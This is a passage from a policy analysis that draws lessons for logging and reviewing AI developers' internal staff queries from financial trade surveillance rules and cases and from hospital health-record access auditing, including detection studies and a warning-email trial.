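Developers also try to influence the rules that would replace their discretion. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic may still be right about particular rules, but lawmakers should be cautious about relying on developers to judge how much oversight developers need.

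The objections are strongest against a law that prescribes how companies review queries, since good methods change quickly and false alarms can harm innocent staff. They are weaker against a narrow duty to log the use of less-restricted versions of the most dangerous models, trace each query to a person, and keep the record for a minimum period. Such a duty could apply to every access route without naming particular tools, and developers could still choose their own review software. It would add storage and security burdens and reduce privacy, but without it an investigator may have nothing to review after an attack.

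## Trader surveillance in finance

Financial regulators already impose duties like these. A US firm that trades securities must keep its staff's business messages for a fixed period, supervise the people who write them, and hand over the records when a regulator asks. Regulators fine firms for gaps in the records even when nobody has shown that a trader did anything else wrong. The regulators' published orders describe how monitoring has failed at banks that have done it for decades.

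### From an order to a disciplinary case

Banks record what their traders write, often what they say on the phone, and every order they place, change or cancel. Software then searches the orders for patterns linked to misconduct, usually after the trading.

One such pattern is spoofing, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of US futures markets, described in a 2020 order against JPMorgan. For example, a trader who wants to buy ten gold contracts cheaply offers to buy them slightly below the current price, then offers to sell 200 with no intention of selling any. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and one of them sells the trader ten contracts. A few seconds later, the trader cancels the offer to sell 200.

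Software could detect spoofing by looking for large orders that a trader cancels soon after a small order on the opposite side has gone through, but only if the bank keeps cancelled orders as well as completed trades. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), an older system for collecting data from brokers covers only completed trades, so investigators need other records to find spoofing. A log of staff queries that kept a model's answers but not the prompts would have a similar defect.

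An alert goes to an analyst, who looks at the trader's other orders, the client's instructions, and messages from around the same time. The flagged activity often has an innocent explanation. For example, market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, cancel most of their orders because they keep updating their prices. If the analyst finds such an explanation, they close the alert and write down why. Otherwise they pass it to more senior compliance staff, who can question the trader, restrict their trading, report them to a regulator or recommend dismissal.

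Banks also block some orders in advance. An SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to stop orders that exceed preset credit or size limits. This is the closest financial equivalent to a blocking classifier, but it doesn't check whether an order is dishonest.

### The rules on keeping and reviewing records

Four sets of rules cover most of this process in the United States and the European Union:

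| Rule | Main duty | How long firms keep the records |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Keep brokers' business communications | Three years |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Supervise staff and review their messages | As in Rule 17a-4 |
| MiFID II, Article 16 | Record calls and messages about trading | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks |
| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 16 | Detect suspicious orders and trades and report them | Five years for analyses of suspicious activity |

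Rule 17a-4 applies to business messages on any channel, including a personal phone, according to FINRA's *Books and Records*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, supervised by the SEC. Brokers must keep messages for three years, and the messages must be easily accessible for the first two, according to Jovanovic's *FINRA Rule 4511 Explained*. Brokers once had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. Since May 2023, they have had the option of a system that allows changes but records who made each one and when. An AI developer faces the same choice between preventing changes to its log and making them detectable.

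Finance's rules on review are stricter than any in the AI laws. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination) to review correspondence and internal messages and to document the review in writing. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own conduct or report to someone they supervise. An AI developer that adopted this principle could not let its chief executive decide who reviews the chief executive's queries.

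Supervisors may use software that searches for suspicious words instead of reading every message, but Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014) quotes FINRA's warning that each supervisor is responsible for any deficiency in the search criteria that makes the system unreasonable. A firm therefore can't excuse a missed message by saying the software never flagged it.

The recording duty in MiFID II, the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, covers phone calls and messages, including those meant to lead to a trade that never happened. Firms must take reasonable steps to prevent employees and contractors from using private devices that the firm cannot record. The Market Abuse Regulation adds a duty to report suspicious orders and trades without delay. Firms must also record why they decided not to report an order or trade, so a regulator can later check the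 alerts an analyst dismissed.

In October 2025, SIFMA (2025), a trade association for US securities firms, asked the SEC to narrow the duty to keep communications and to set a uniform retention period of three years, instead of the five that currently apply to investment advisers. In *Communications Retention Rules*, SIFMA also objects that firms are strictly liable for missing records even when they have robust policies. It proposes a safe harbour for firms with reasonable policies and procedures.

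A safe harbour would be fairer to a careful firm whose employee ignored clear instructions, and might make firms more willing to report gaps. But it would also reward firms for good policies even if nobody followed them. A better compromise might be to reduce the penalty for firms that find and report their own gaps quickly.

### Messages on personal phones

Strict liability became expensive when US regulators discovered how much work bankers were doing on their own phones. In December 2021, the CFTC found that JPMorgan employees, including senior ones, had used personal text messages and WhatsApp for work since at least July 2015. The bank paid the CFTC $75 million and the SEC another $125 million. In September 2022, the SEC fined 16 firms a combined $1.1 billion for similar failures. By late 2024, its penalties for unrecorded messages had passed $2 billion across more than 100 firms.

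These penalties were for failing to keep and supervise records, so they do not prove that the missing messages concealed fraud. Many of the messages were probably about ordinary business. But an investigator who needed one could recover it only if it was still on somebody's phone.

A bank could keep every email while its traders did half their talking on WhatsApp, so checking that it has stored all the messages in its own systems won't detect this problem. Sometimes a recorded conversation reveals the gap, for example if one trader asks another to continue by text, but a conversation that starts on WhatsApp leaves nothing in the bank's records.

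The involvement of senior staff made enforcement harder, because junior employees learn which rules matter partly by watching their managers. An AI developer would have the same problem if it required ordinary researchers to use a logged tool but let research leaders query models without it.

Developers have one advantage over banks: a trader can hold the same conversation on any phone, but a helpful-only model normally runs only on computers the developer controls. If the developer protects the model's weights and logs every service that runs them, staff can't easily move their queries elsewhere. They could still use another company's public model on a personal device, but they would face that model's safeguards.

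### Orders that never reached the software

In June 2021, while connecting to a new exchange, JPMorgan discovered that its surveillance software had been missing orders on other exchanges. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), the gaps affected at least 30 trading venues, and some dated back to at least 2014. On one US exchange, the software missed billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021, more than 99 per cent of those it should have examined.

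JPMorgan had failed to configure some of its data feeds correctly. It had a quarterly process for checking that its surveillance systems received complete data, but it exempted feeds that came directly from an exchange because it assumed that data from such a "golden source" did not need testing. The bank still needed to check that all of the exchange's data had arrived, even though the data may well have been accurate.

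JPMorgan said that most of the missing messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that reached the exchange through the bank, so the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence of how closely it watched its own traders. Anthropic's missing classifier flags also concerned outsiders, in this case contractors on its feedback platforms. An institution may pay less attention to outsiders who use its access, even though it knows less about them than about its own staff.

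The timing is also a reason for caution about self-reports. In September 2020, JPMorgan settled charges of spoofing and failing to supervise its traders for $920 million. As part of the settlement, it told the CFTC that its improved systems covered more than 40 futures and options exchanges. It discovered the gaps nine months later and reported them to the regulator in 2021. The bank says it did not know about them when it settled. Johnson (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* that the improvements had failed.

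JPMorgan had strong reason to check its surveillance in 2020, but it still gave the regulator incomplete information. The number of exchanges a surveillance system covers does not show what share of the orders on each exchange the system receives. Similarly, an AI developer might state that it logs "all internal tools", and everyone involved might believe it, while the logs miss some of the queries made through those tools.

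In 2024, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it $98.2 million. The CFTC (2024) fined it $200 million but gave credit for up to $100 million paid to the other two regulators. The total was therefore about $448 million, a little over three days of the bank's 2023 profit.

The regulators did not need to prove that the surveillance gaps had allowed misconduct. Lambert (2024), in *JP Morgan Fined for Trading Platform Surveillance Gaps*, reported that neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve cited any misconduct or direct harm to customers. Under the CFTC's rules, inadequate supervision is itself a violation. California's SB 53 has no comparable duty to supervise staff, so a developer with similar gaps might face no penalty.

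A penalty also can't directly deter a mistake that nobody has noticed, but it can give other firms a reason to look for similar mistakes. The CFTC's enforcement director said he hoped firms would test whether complete data were reaching their surveillance systems.

The OCC's *Consent Order* required more specific changes. JPMorgan had to keep an accurate list of every trading venue it used, compare the venues' data with its own automatically wherever possible, and pay for an independent assessment of the whole programme. It also had to search the missed data for misconduct. Until the OCC was satisfied, the bank needed permission to start using a new venue.

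Most of these measures would suit an AI developer. It could list every route by which staff reach a model and open new ones only after test queries had appeared in the log. The developer should remain responsible for vendors' platforms. Johnson made the same point about banks that buy surveillance software, writing that relying on an outside provider is no defence.

The OCC lifted its consent order on 30 March 2026 in a one-page *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2026), explaining only that the bank's safety and compliance no longer required it. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reported no further reason. The decision suggests that the repairs satisfied the regulator, but it does not reveal whether the search of the missed orders uncovered any misconduct.

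### What stored messages proved

The best-known evidence for keeping messages comes from two scandals over financial benchmarks. Libor was an interest rate calculated each day from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. A small change in it could be worth a lot to a trader, so traders asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to move them up or down, often in writing. One trader promised to open a bottle of Bollinger to thank a contact at Barclays for a helpful estimate.

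Barclays paid US and UK authorities about $450 million in 2012. Investigators learned the motive and who was involved from the messages. Without them, they would have had only a series of estimates that looked a little high or low, and each could have been an honest judgement. Some of the conduct dated from 2005, seven years before the settlement, so deleting messages after three years could have destroyed important evidence.

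Currency traders at several banks used private chat rooms, one of which they called "The Cartel", to share information about clients' orders and coordinate their trading around the time each day when a benchmark exchange rate was set. In November 2014, the CFTC fined five banks more than $1.4 billion and reproduced parts of the chats in its orders against them.

These records worked less well against individuals. In 2018, a New York jury acquitted three former members of "The Cartel" of conspiring to fix prices. In January 2022, a US appeals court reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had not proved that the estimates the traders influenced were false. In July 2025, the UK Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two more traders, ruling that the trial judges had misdirected the juries. The main dispute in both appeals was whether the traders'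 conduct was a crime, not whether they had sent the messages.

AI developers should expect similar disputes. A stored prompt may prove that an engineer asked a helpful-only model how to break into a router, but it can establish that the engineer broke a rule only if the company had already decided who may ask such questions and for what purpose.

### Alerts and tips

The banks had stored most of these incriminating messages for years without acting on them. The Wall Street Journal questioned Libor's accuracy in 2008, and Bloomberg reported in 2013 that traders were rigging currency rates. Both did so before any regulator had brought a case. Retention helped in these scandals mainly by preserving evidence until somebody else reported the misconduct.

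Tips were also the most common way of detecting other kinds of workplace fraud in a 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Among cases its members had investigated, tips uncovered 43 per cent and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 14 per cent. These figures include many thefts and false expense claims and exclude undetected fraud, so they can't show how well trade surveillance works. But they suggest that a company should make it safe and easy for colleagues to report suspicions, even if it also buys surveillance software.

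Banks publish little about how many alerts they raise or how many prove false, but they monitor so many order messages that some false alerts are inevitable. If a rule wrongly flags one message in a million, a billion messages will produce a thousand false alerts, which may outnumber the true ones because misconduct is rare. A bank can reduce false alerts by making its rules less sensitive, but it will then miss more spoofing.

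An AI developer may have to rely more on surveillance, and less on tips, than a bank does. Market manipulation takes money from other traders, who may notice strange prices and complain. Nobody outside an AI developer is likely to notice an employee asking a model about nerve agents, and the employee may not need help from colleagues who could report it. However, AI models can now interpret ordinary conversation, whereas banks in the Libor period relied heavily on lists of suspicious words.

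### Names in the Consolidated Audit Trail

Banks watch their own traders and clients, but a manipulator may use several brokers. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) lets US regulators follow orders for shares and listed options across the whole market, from placement to execution or cancellation. In 2012, after years of piecing together data from incompatible systems, the SEC required the exchanges to develop it. Each firm that handles an order gives it an identifier, and the CAT links those identifiers, much as task numbers can link an agent's queries.

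The CAT is much larger than its designers expected. The SEC's concept release gives a forecast of about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. Its budget for 2025 was initially $248 million, more than four times the SEC's original estimate of annual costs. The exchanges cut the budget to $156 million for 2026.

Privacy caused the longest dispute. The original plan was to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers, and store them separately from their trades. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* objected that the system held personal information on all investors "regardless of whether they are breaking any rules". Another trade group argued that this violated the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025) explains that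 there was also a security risk, because a thief who stole customers' details might be able to impersonate them and get into their accounts.

The SEC gave way in stages over customers' personal details. In 2020, it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of most individual US customers. On 13 January, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) extended this exemption to all customers, including companies and foreigners, and required the deletion of the details already in the system.

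Regulators can still follow one customer's trading, because the CAT gives each customer a code that is the same at every broker. The broker converts the customer's social security number into a different value, and a separate part of the CAT then converts that value into the code, which the broker never learns. An investigator can see that orders from three accounts belong to one customer without knowing who it is, and has to ask a broker for the name.

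This compromise preserves most of the CAT's value for detecting manipulation, but regulators take longer to identify a suspect. The SEC originally wanted names in the system to avoid this delay, but later decided the benefit no longer justified the risk, partly because thieves had become more sophisticated and partly because regulators could get the names fairly efficiently anyway.

The people who search the CAT could misuse it too. The plan already requires individual logins, role-based restrictions and access logs. In April 2026, the SEC asked the public how to stop a "bad actor" at a regulator from monitoring someone out of personal, competitive or political animus, and whether AI could help detect such misuse.

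In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and funding it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would report substantially the same data and would have to keep most of the clocks they use to time trades within 50 milliseconds of a federal standard. Clear responsibility might make the system cheaper and easier to manage. But an agency that investigates traders would also own the records, which makes independent checks on its searches more important. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

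An AI developer could use coded identities for routine review. Its software could still link forty questions from the same employee over ten weeks, but reviewers would see the employee's name only after a separate team approved a request to reveal it. Codes would protect staff less than they protect investors, because a few prompts about a particular project might be enough for a colleague to guess who wrote them. Reviewers also need to know something about the person's job, which makes guessing easier.

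### How far the comparison holds

Traders and AI staff both use powerful systems under individual logins, and their employers can record what they do by default. Both could do enough harm to justify more monitoring than most office workers would accept. An AI developer can therefore adopt many of the practices used in trader surveillance, including fixed retention periods, written reasons for closing an alert, and regular tests for missing data.

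Finance's independent checks are harder to apply to staff queries. When a bank sends an order to an exchange, the exchange keeps its own record. JPMorgan could have found the gaps in its surveillance years earlier by comparing the exchanges' records with its own. A query to an internal model usually leaves no record outside the company, so the company has to create a second record itself, and the same managers may control both.

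Bank regulators can also examine banks' records, order them to fix problems and restrict their business. The OCC could stop JPMorgan from adding trading venues. No US regulator has clear authority to respond to inadequate logging by stopping a frontier developer from giving staff another way to reach a helpful-only model. The developer might voluntarily hire an outside auditor, but it could also end the contract.

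Finance has had much longer than AI developers to define misconduct, though the Libor appeals show that even its definitions can fail in court. Congress banned spoofing by name only in 2010. There is no similar offence of improperly questioning an AI model. An employee who uses one to plan an attack may be committing a crime, but most of the behaviour a developer would want to investigate, such as repeated questions about toxins unrelated to the employee's work, is probably legal. The developer therefore has to write its own rules and explain them to staff before it can fairly punish anyone for breaking them.

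A bank that discovers spoofing a month later can still compensate the victims and discipline the trader, but compensation is of little use after a biological attack. An AI developer therefore has a stronger reason to examine the most dangerous queries immediately, even if it reviews the rest overnight as a bank might.

The greatest difference between traders and AI researchers is that traders' work varies less. A trader places, changes and cancels orders for a limited range of products, so a bank can compare one day's trading with thousands of others. In a single day, an AI researcher may ask a question about protein folding, debug a training run, and try to make a model explain how to steal passwords, and all three could be part of the job. An alert for unusual activity would flag many of the best researchers because their job is to try new things.

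Banks partly solve this by setting different thresholds for different trading desks. A developer could do the same for its teams, and ask staff to register unusual experiments in advance. But a bank can test its alerts on orders from known cases of spoofing, whereas there are no public cases of employees using less-restricted models to prepare an attack, so a developer would have to test mostly on invented cases.

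## Access auditing of health records

It is hard to predict which patients' records a doctor or nurse will need. Hospitals therefore let many staff open almost any record, but they log each access and look for misuse afterwards. They mainly look for snooping, which means opening a record without a work reason, for instance to read about a celebrity, a neighbour or a colleague.

### Why hospitals check afterwards

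Hospitals typically give many more people access to a health record than have a reason to open it, because refusing access can kill a patient and a precise list of who may open what would be hard to maintain. In Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, the computer scientist Daniel Fabbri gives the example of a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies in an emergency and orders a drug the patient is allergic to. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) notes that medical students and junior doctors may change departments as often as once a week.

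The access logs are simple. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, each entry had four main fields: the time, the staff member, the patient, and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports. Such an entry shows who opened a record but not why.

Many hospitals let staff open sensitive records, such as those of celebrities or the hospital's own employees, only through an emergency override known as "breaking the glass". *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the user confirms their identity again and enters a specific reason, and a designated member of the security or compliance staff checks each use.

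Some systems also notify patients of emergency access to their records. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes an override that warns the clinician that the system will log the event, then opens the record until the clinician next logs out. The organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every use, and the patient, if registered, receives an email.

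Norway's guidance is stricter. The Norwegian Directorate of eHealth's *Access control* requires that somebody has decided to give a patient care before a person can open that patient's record. The person's role alone is not enough. The system must record the decision, though it can do so automatically in standard cases, so each access has a recorded purpose from the start.

### What US law requires

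US hospitals must follow the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. Several of its requirements match the questions about staff queries to AI models:

- **Attribution.** A hospital must give each user a unique name or number for tracking their identity, according to eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. It must also have a procedure for getting necessary records in an emergency.
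- **Logging.** It must have "audit controls", which KFMC's *45 CFR 164.312 Technical safeguards* defines as mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information.
- **Review.** Under a separate section, § 164.308, it must regularly review records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports.

HIPAA thus requires all three, whereas none of the AI laws clearly requires any of them for staff queries. But HIPAA does not define "regularly" or set a minimum share of accesses to review. Michigan's hospitals logged more than four million accesses in one week, so a compliance officer who read 50 of them every Friday would be reviewing regularly while seeing about one in 80,000. Hospitals must also keep required documentation for six years, but the rule does not specify whether this includes raw access logs.

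In January 2025, HHS proposed the largest revision of the Security Rule in more than a decade. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would abolish the distinction between "required" measures and "addressable" ones, which a hospital can replace or omit if it documents a good reason. The proposal would also require some organisations to tell others within 24 hours when a worker's access to patient data ends.

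The government has reclassified the revision as a "long-term action" and moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes a widespread backlash against the proposal. The existing duties on unique logins, audit controls and regular review remain in force.

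### Three hospitals that paid

In 2011, the health system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) paid HHS $865,500 after two celebrity patients complained. HHS found that staff had repeatedly opened patients' records without a work reason between 2005 and 2008. UCLA's logs showed who had opened the records. The hospital moved to dismiss at least 13 staff who had looked at Britney Spears's record in 2008, for example.

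UCLA often checked its access log only after someone else had noticed a problem. The actress Farrah Fawcett suspected that staff were leaking details of her cancer treatment to a tabloid. When the cancer returned in 2007, she told almost nobody, and the story appeared within days. The hospital then found that one employee had opened her record more often than her own doctors had. Routinely counting how often each employee opened celebrities' records could have revealed this much earlier. HHS faulted UCLA for failing to train staff, discipline them, and adequately reduce the risk of snooping.

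Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 after someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open records every day. IAPP's *$5.5M HIPAA fine shows importance of audit* reports that this went undetected for a year and affected 80,000 people. Mintz's *Failure of Audit Controls Can Cost $$$* (2017) gives the total number of people affected as 115,143.

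Memorial had policies on access but did not regularly review what users at affiliated practices did, although its own risk assessments had identified the problem for several years. Software could have found the login by comparing active accounts with a list of people who still worked at each practice, without anyone having to judge whether a particular access was legitimate. A similar comparison could have exposed the misuse of the contractors' key at Anthropic.

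At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state, access to patient records could be traced to individuals but was too broad. Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement* reports that 23 security guards in the emergency department used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients. *WA Hospital Fined $240K After Nosy ER Guards Probe Patient Records* (Commins, 2023) states that the hospital reported this itself in 2018 and settled five years later. It agreed to assess its security risks, improve its procedures and train its staff.

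When nearly two dozen people in one department break the same rule, either nobody is checking or staff do not believe anyone is. The case also shows how access can spread beyond the people who need it. Doctors and nurses need to open unfamiliar patients' records in a hurry, but a security guard rarely needs to read treatment notes. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving all its staff access to a helpful-only model because a few testing teams need it.

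### Filtering out accesses with an explanation

The cases above involved obvious patterns. Finding a nurse who looks up one former boyfriend is much harder, because the log contains millions of similar entries. Some hospitals use simple rules that flag an access if the employee and patient share a surname, work in the same department or live near each other. Imprivata (2015), which sells security software to hospitals, warned that such rules often have high false positive rates.

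Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for an innocent explanation for each access, rather than for suspicious accesses, and leaves any it can't explain for a person to review. An explanation is a path through the hospital's database that connects the patient to the employee. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the path runs from Alice to the appointment to Dave, and explains why Dave opened her record. The software can turn the path into a sentence that a patient or compliance officer can read.

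Fabbri and LeFevre tested whether they could explain why staff opened patients' records, using a week of data from Michigan with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 staff to the records of 124,000 patients. Basic explanations, such as appointments, visits, documents and earlier access by the same person, accounted for 90 per cent of accesses, and earlier access explained most of these. When they considered only the first time each employee opened a particular patient's record, appointments, visits and documents explained 11 per cent.

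The main reason was missing information. In about 75 per cent of these first accesses, the patient had a recorded event, but the event usually named only the doctor. A nurse who worked with that doctor had good reason to open the patient's record, yet nothing in the database connected the nurse to the doctor.

To fill this gap, the software inferred from the log who worked together. It gave each pair of employees, u and v, a score

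W(u, v) = Σ 1/n<sub>p</sub><sup>2</sup>

where the sum covers every patient p whose record both had opened, and n<sub>p</sub> is the number of staff who had opened that record. If only two people opened a record, it adds 1/4 to their score. If 20 people did, it adds only 1/400 to the score of any pair among them, since sharing a popular record is weak evidence of working together. The software then grouped employees with high scores. One group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another matched psychiatric care, including the medical students who happened to be there that week.

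With these groups, the software explained more than 94 per cent of accesses on the last day of the log. This leaves far fewer to review, but if the same rate held all week, as many as 270,000 accesses would still be unexplained. Most of these would presumably be legitimate too. Departments with many unexplained accesses included anaesthetics and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines all over the hospital. An AI developer would probably have the same difficulty with security and infrastructure engineers, who help every team.

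The researchers had no confirmed cases of snooping to test on, so they added fake accesses that paired employees and patients at random. In the main test with groups, more than 90 per cent of the accesses that the software explained were real. But this was an easy test, because a random employee and patient are almost never connected. Real snoops often choose people they know, and if a nurse looks up a colleague from the same ward, the database may link them in a way that the software accepts as an explanation.

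Adding more data can also lead the software to explain fake accesses. When Fabbri and LeFevre added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the share of explained accesses that were real fell to 66 per cent at one level of grouping.

Treating earlier access as an explanation for later access is even riskier, because an employee who opens a record once without a reason appears to have a reason the next time. A safer rule would accept earlier access only if the first access had its own explanation.

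Fabbri told Healthcare IT News that auditing in real time can raise more false alarms, because the information that explains an access often appears in the record only later. Waiting a day can therefore make review more accurate, but it does not help if the harm is immediate.

### Learning from past violations

Another approach is to train software on accesses that security officers have already judged. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) used data from two Boston hospitals, which logged 34.1 million accesses in six months of 2009. Officers had labelled only 1,504 of these, and about one in eight of the labelled accesses were violations.

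Menon and colleagues adapted a method that online shops use to recommend products. It learns which groups of staff and patients tend to appear together in violations, and combines this with details such as a shared surname or a recent visit to the clinic. They measured how often a model gave a violation a higher suspicion score than a legitimate access. The best earlier method they tested, without information about past violations, did so 97 per cent of the time, and theirs did so 99 per cent. When set to find nearly every violation, their method also raised less than a quarter as many false alarms as the earlier one.

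However, officers had mostly labelled accesses that already looked obviously wrong, so the result may not apply to subtle snooping. The sample also contained far more violations than a normal day's log would. If a model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the full 34.1 million accesses, it would raise about 341,000 false alarms in six months, or nearly 1,900 a day. Researchers rarely test detection methods on real audit logs, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*.

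There were few labels because each one took so much work. To judge a single access, an officer might have to make several phone calls, search different systems and interview the employee's supervisor. Officers could generally review no more than a few hundred cases per period. The software was most useful to them for directing their limited time to the riskiest cases, and further gains in accuracy mattered less.

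An earlier study using the same data led the hospitals to investigate people whom the software had flagged. One faced dismissal, and others received warnings and more training. Some staff had not known that they were forbidden to open relatives' records, so the hospitals also ran a campaign to explain the rules. An AI developer that starts reviewing queries should expect the same, since its staff may not know which uses of a less-restricted model it forbids.

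### How often staff override the rules

An emergency override is easy to audit only if people rarely use it. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied a hospital where staff could open records outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. Staff did this too often for it to count as an exception. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the hospital could not feasibly audit the log for misuse because it was so large and many of the reasons were preset or uninformative.

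A larger study in Buenos Aires found much the same. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, examined 20.5 million accesses at the Hospital Italiano between July 2013 and June 2014. Rules based on the user's job and the patient's recent visits allowed 85 per cent of them automatically. For the other 15 per cent, about 8,400 a day, a window asked the user to choose a reason or write one.

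Staff wrote their own reason more than a million times, and 52 per cent of these entries were nonsense or unclear acronyms. As the year went on, fewer people wrote a reason and more chose "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. The hospital did not check whether the claim was true. Alassia and colleagues suspect that staff came to see the window as an obstacle and took the fastest way past it.

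The readable entries were still useful for finding legitimate work that the rules did not cover. About 19 per cent of the written reasons came from nutrition staff, and referrals and billing each accounted for about 12 per cent. The hospital could change the rules to interrupt people doing this work less often. The study covers one hospital and a prompt that appeared in routine work as well as emergencies, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat a rarer and more serious warning.

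Even where overrides are rare, managers may not know about them. *Handling of personal information* (2024), from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies. The national health record system had logged at least one emergency override at each of them in 2022, but 65 per cent of those that answered the question reported none. Less than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed their access logs. Only 28 per cent made their own note of each override, and all but one of those sets of notes appeared incomplete.

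The regulator could discover this because a national agency kept a second record that the clinics did not control. The regulator also found that written policies often did not match practice. Of the 89 respondents whose policies covered what records to keep, almost half kept no records.

### A trial of warning emails

Evidence that review can change behaviour comes from a randomised trial at a large US academic medical centre. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports on 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system caught opening records without authority between January and July 2018. The centre randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email the night they were caught, saying that they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose" and that unauthorised access violated privacy. The other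 225 were not contacted until the trial ended.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and an email costs almost nothing. But the trial has several weaknesses. It took place at one institution, and Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The title calls the trial "nonrandomized", although the text describes random selection. One sentence in the methods concerns a test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another study. These weaknesses don't explain a twentyfold difference, but they are a reason to replicate the trial.

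The trial also tested whether an email deters employees already caught snooping, which is a narrower question than whether monitoring deters snooping. All 444 employees had broken the rules even though the centre had a system for catching them, and the email told recipients that somebody had noticed. It might have worked by making detection seem more certain, reminding people of a rule, or embarrassing them.

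Of the 326 further violations in the unwarned group, 313 (96 per cent) involved the patient whose record the employee had first opened. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that a warning stops people from returning to the same record, but little evidence about its effect on people who open many different ones. Software that treated any earlier access as an explanation for a later one would not have flagged any of the 313.

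### Patients who can read the log

Patients who can see who opened their record may recognise a name that no software would flag, such as a former spouse who works in another department. The Norwegian Directorate of eHealth's *Patient access to incident registers* says patients should be able to find out who opened their record, how often, when, and what they used the information for. A patient can ask orally or in writing, and the hospital must respond within 30 days. Sweden, Denmark and Finland also let patients check access to their records, though the detail varies.

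The United States considered a similar right. In May 2011, HHS proposed letting patients get a report naming everyone who had opened their electronic records in the previous three years. Hospitals objected to the cost, argued that few patients wanted such reports, and worried that angry patients might harass staff. In December 2018, HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

Fabbri and LeFevre note that patients reading these reports often don't recognise the names of people who had good reason to open their records, such as the radiologist who read an X-ray. A list of 150 unfamiliar names might cause many pointless complaints. Their software was partly meant to solve this by putting explanations beside the names, so that patients could concentrate on the accesses left unexplained.

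*I v. Finland*, Europe's leading case on missing access records, concerned a nurse with HIV who was also a patient at the public hospital where she worked. In the early 1990s, she began to suspect that colleagues had read her record, which staff in other departments could open freely. She asked who had looked at it, but the hospital could not tell her. Its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed them by department instead of by person, and deleted even those once the file went back to the archive.

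She sued in Finland and lost because she could not prove that anyone had read her record without permission. In July 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. The Court reasoned that she would have been in a better position if the hospital had either restricted access to the staff treating her or kept a log of everyone who opened her file. It considered it unfair to make her prove something that only the hospital's missing records could show. The Court awarded her about €13,800 in damages, plus costs.

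The ruling concerned a patient's rights against a state, so it does not directly require AI companies to log their staff's queries. But its reasoning about proof also applies well to them. A developer that keeps no log should not be able to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that its staff did nothing wrong.

### How far clinicians resemble AI staff

Hospitals usually give staff wide access to records because a patient may die if a doctor has to wait ten minutes for permission. That reason is much weaker at an AI developer, where a researcher who waits a day for a helpful-only model usually loses only a day's work. Misuse of such a model could also be more dangerous than snooping in health records, because the model could help someone build a weapon. A developer can therefore require approval before staff use its least restricted models, and rely on later checks mainly for ordinary internal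 use. It might still want an emergency override for engineers responding to a live cyberattack, with the time limit and automatic report that some hospitals use.

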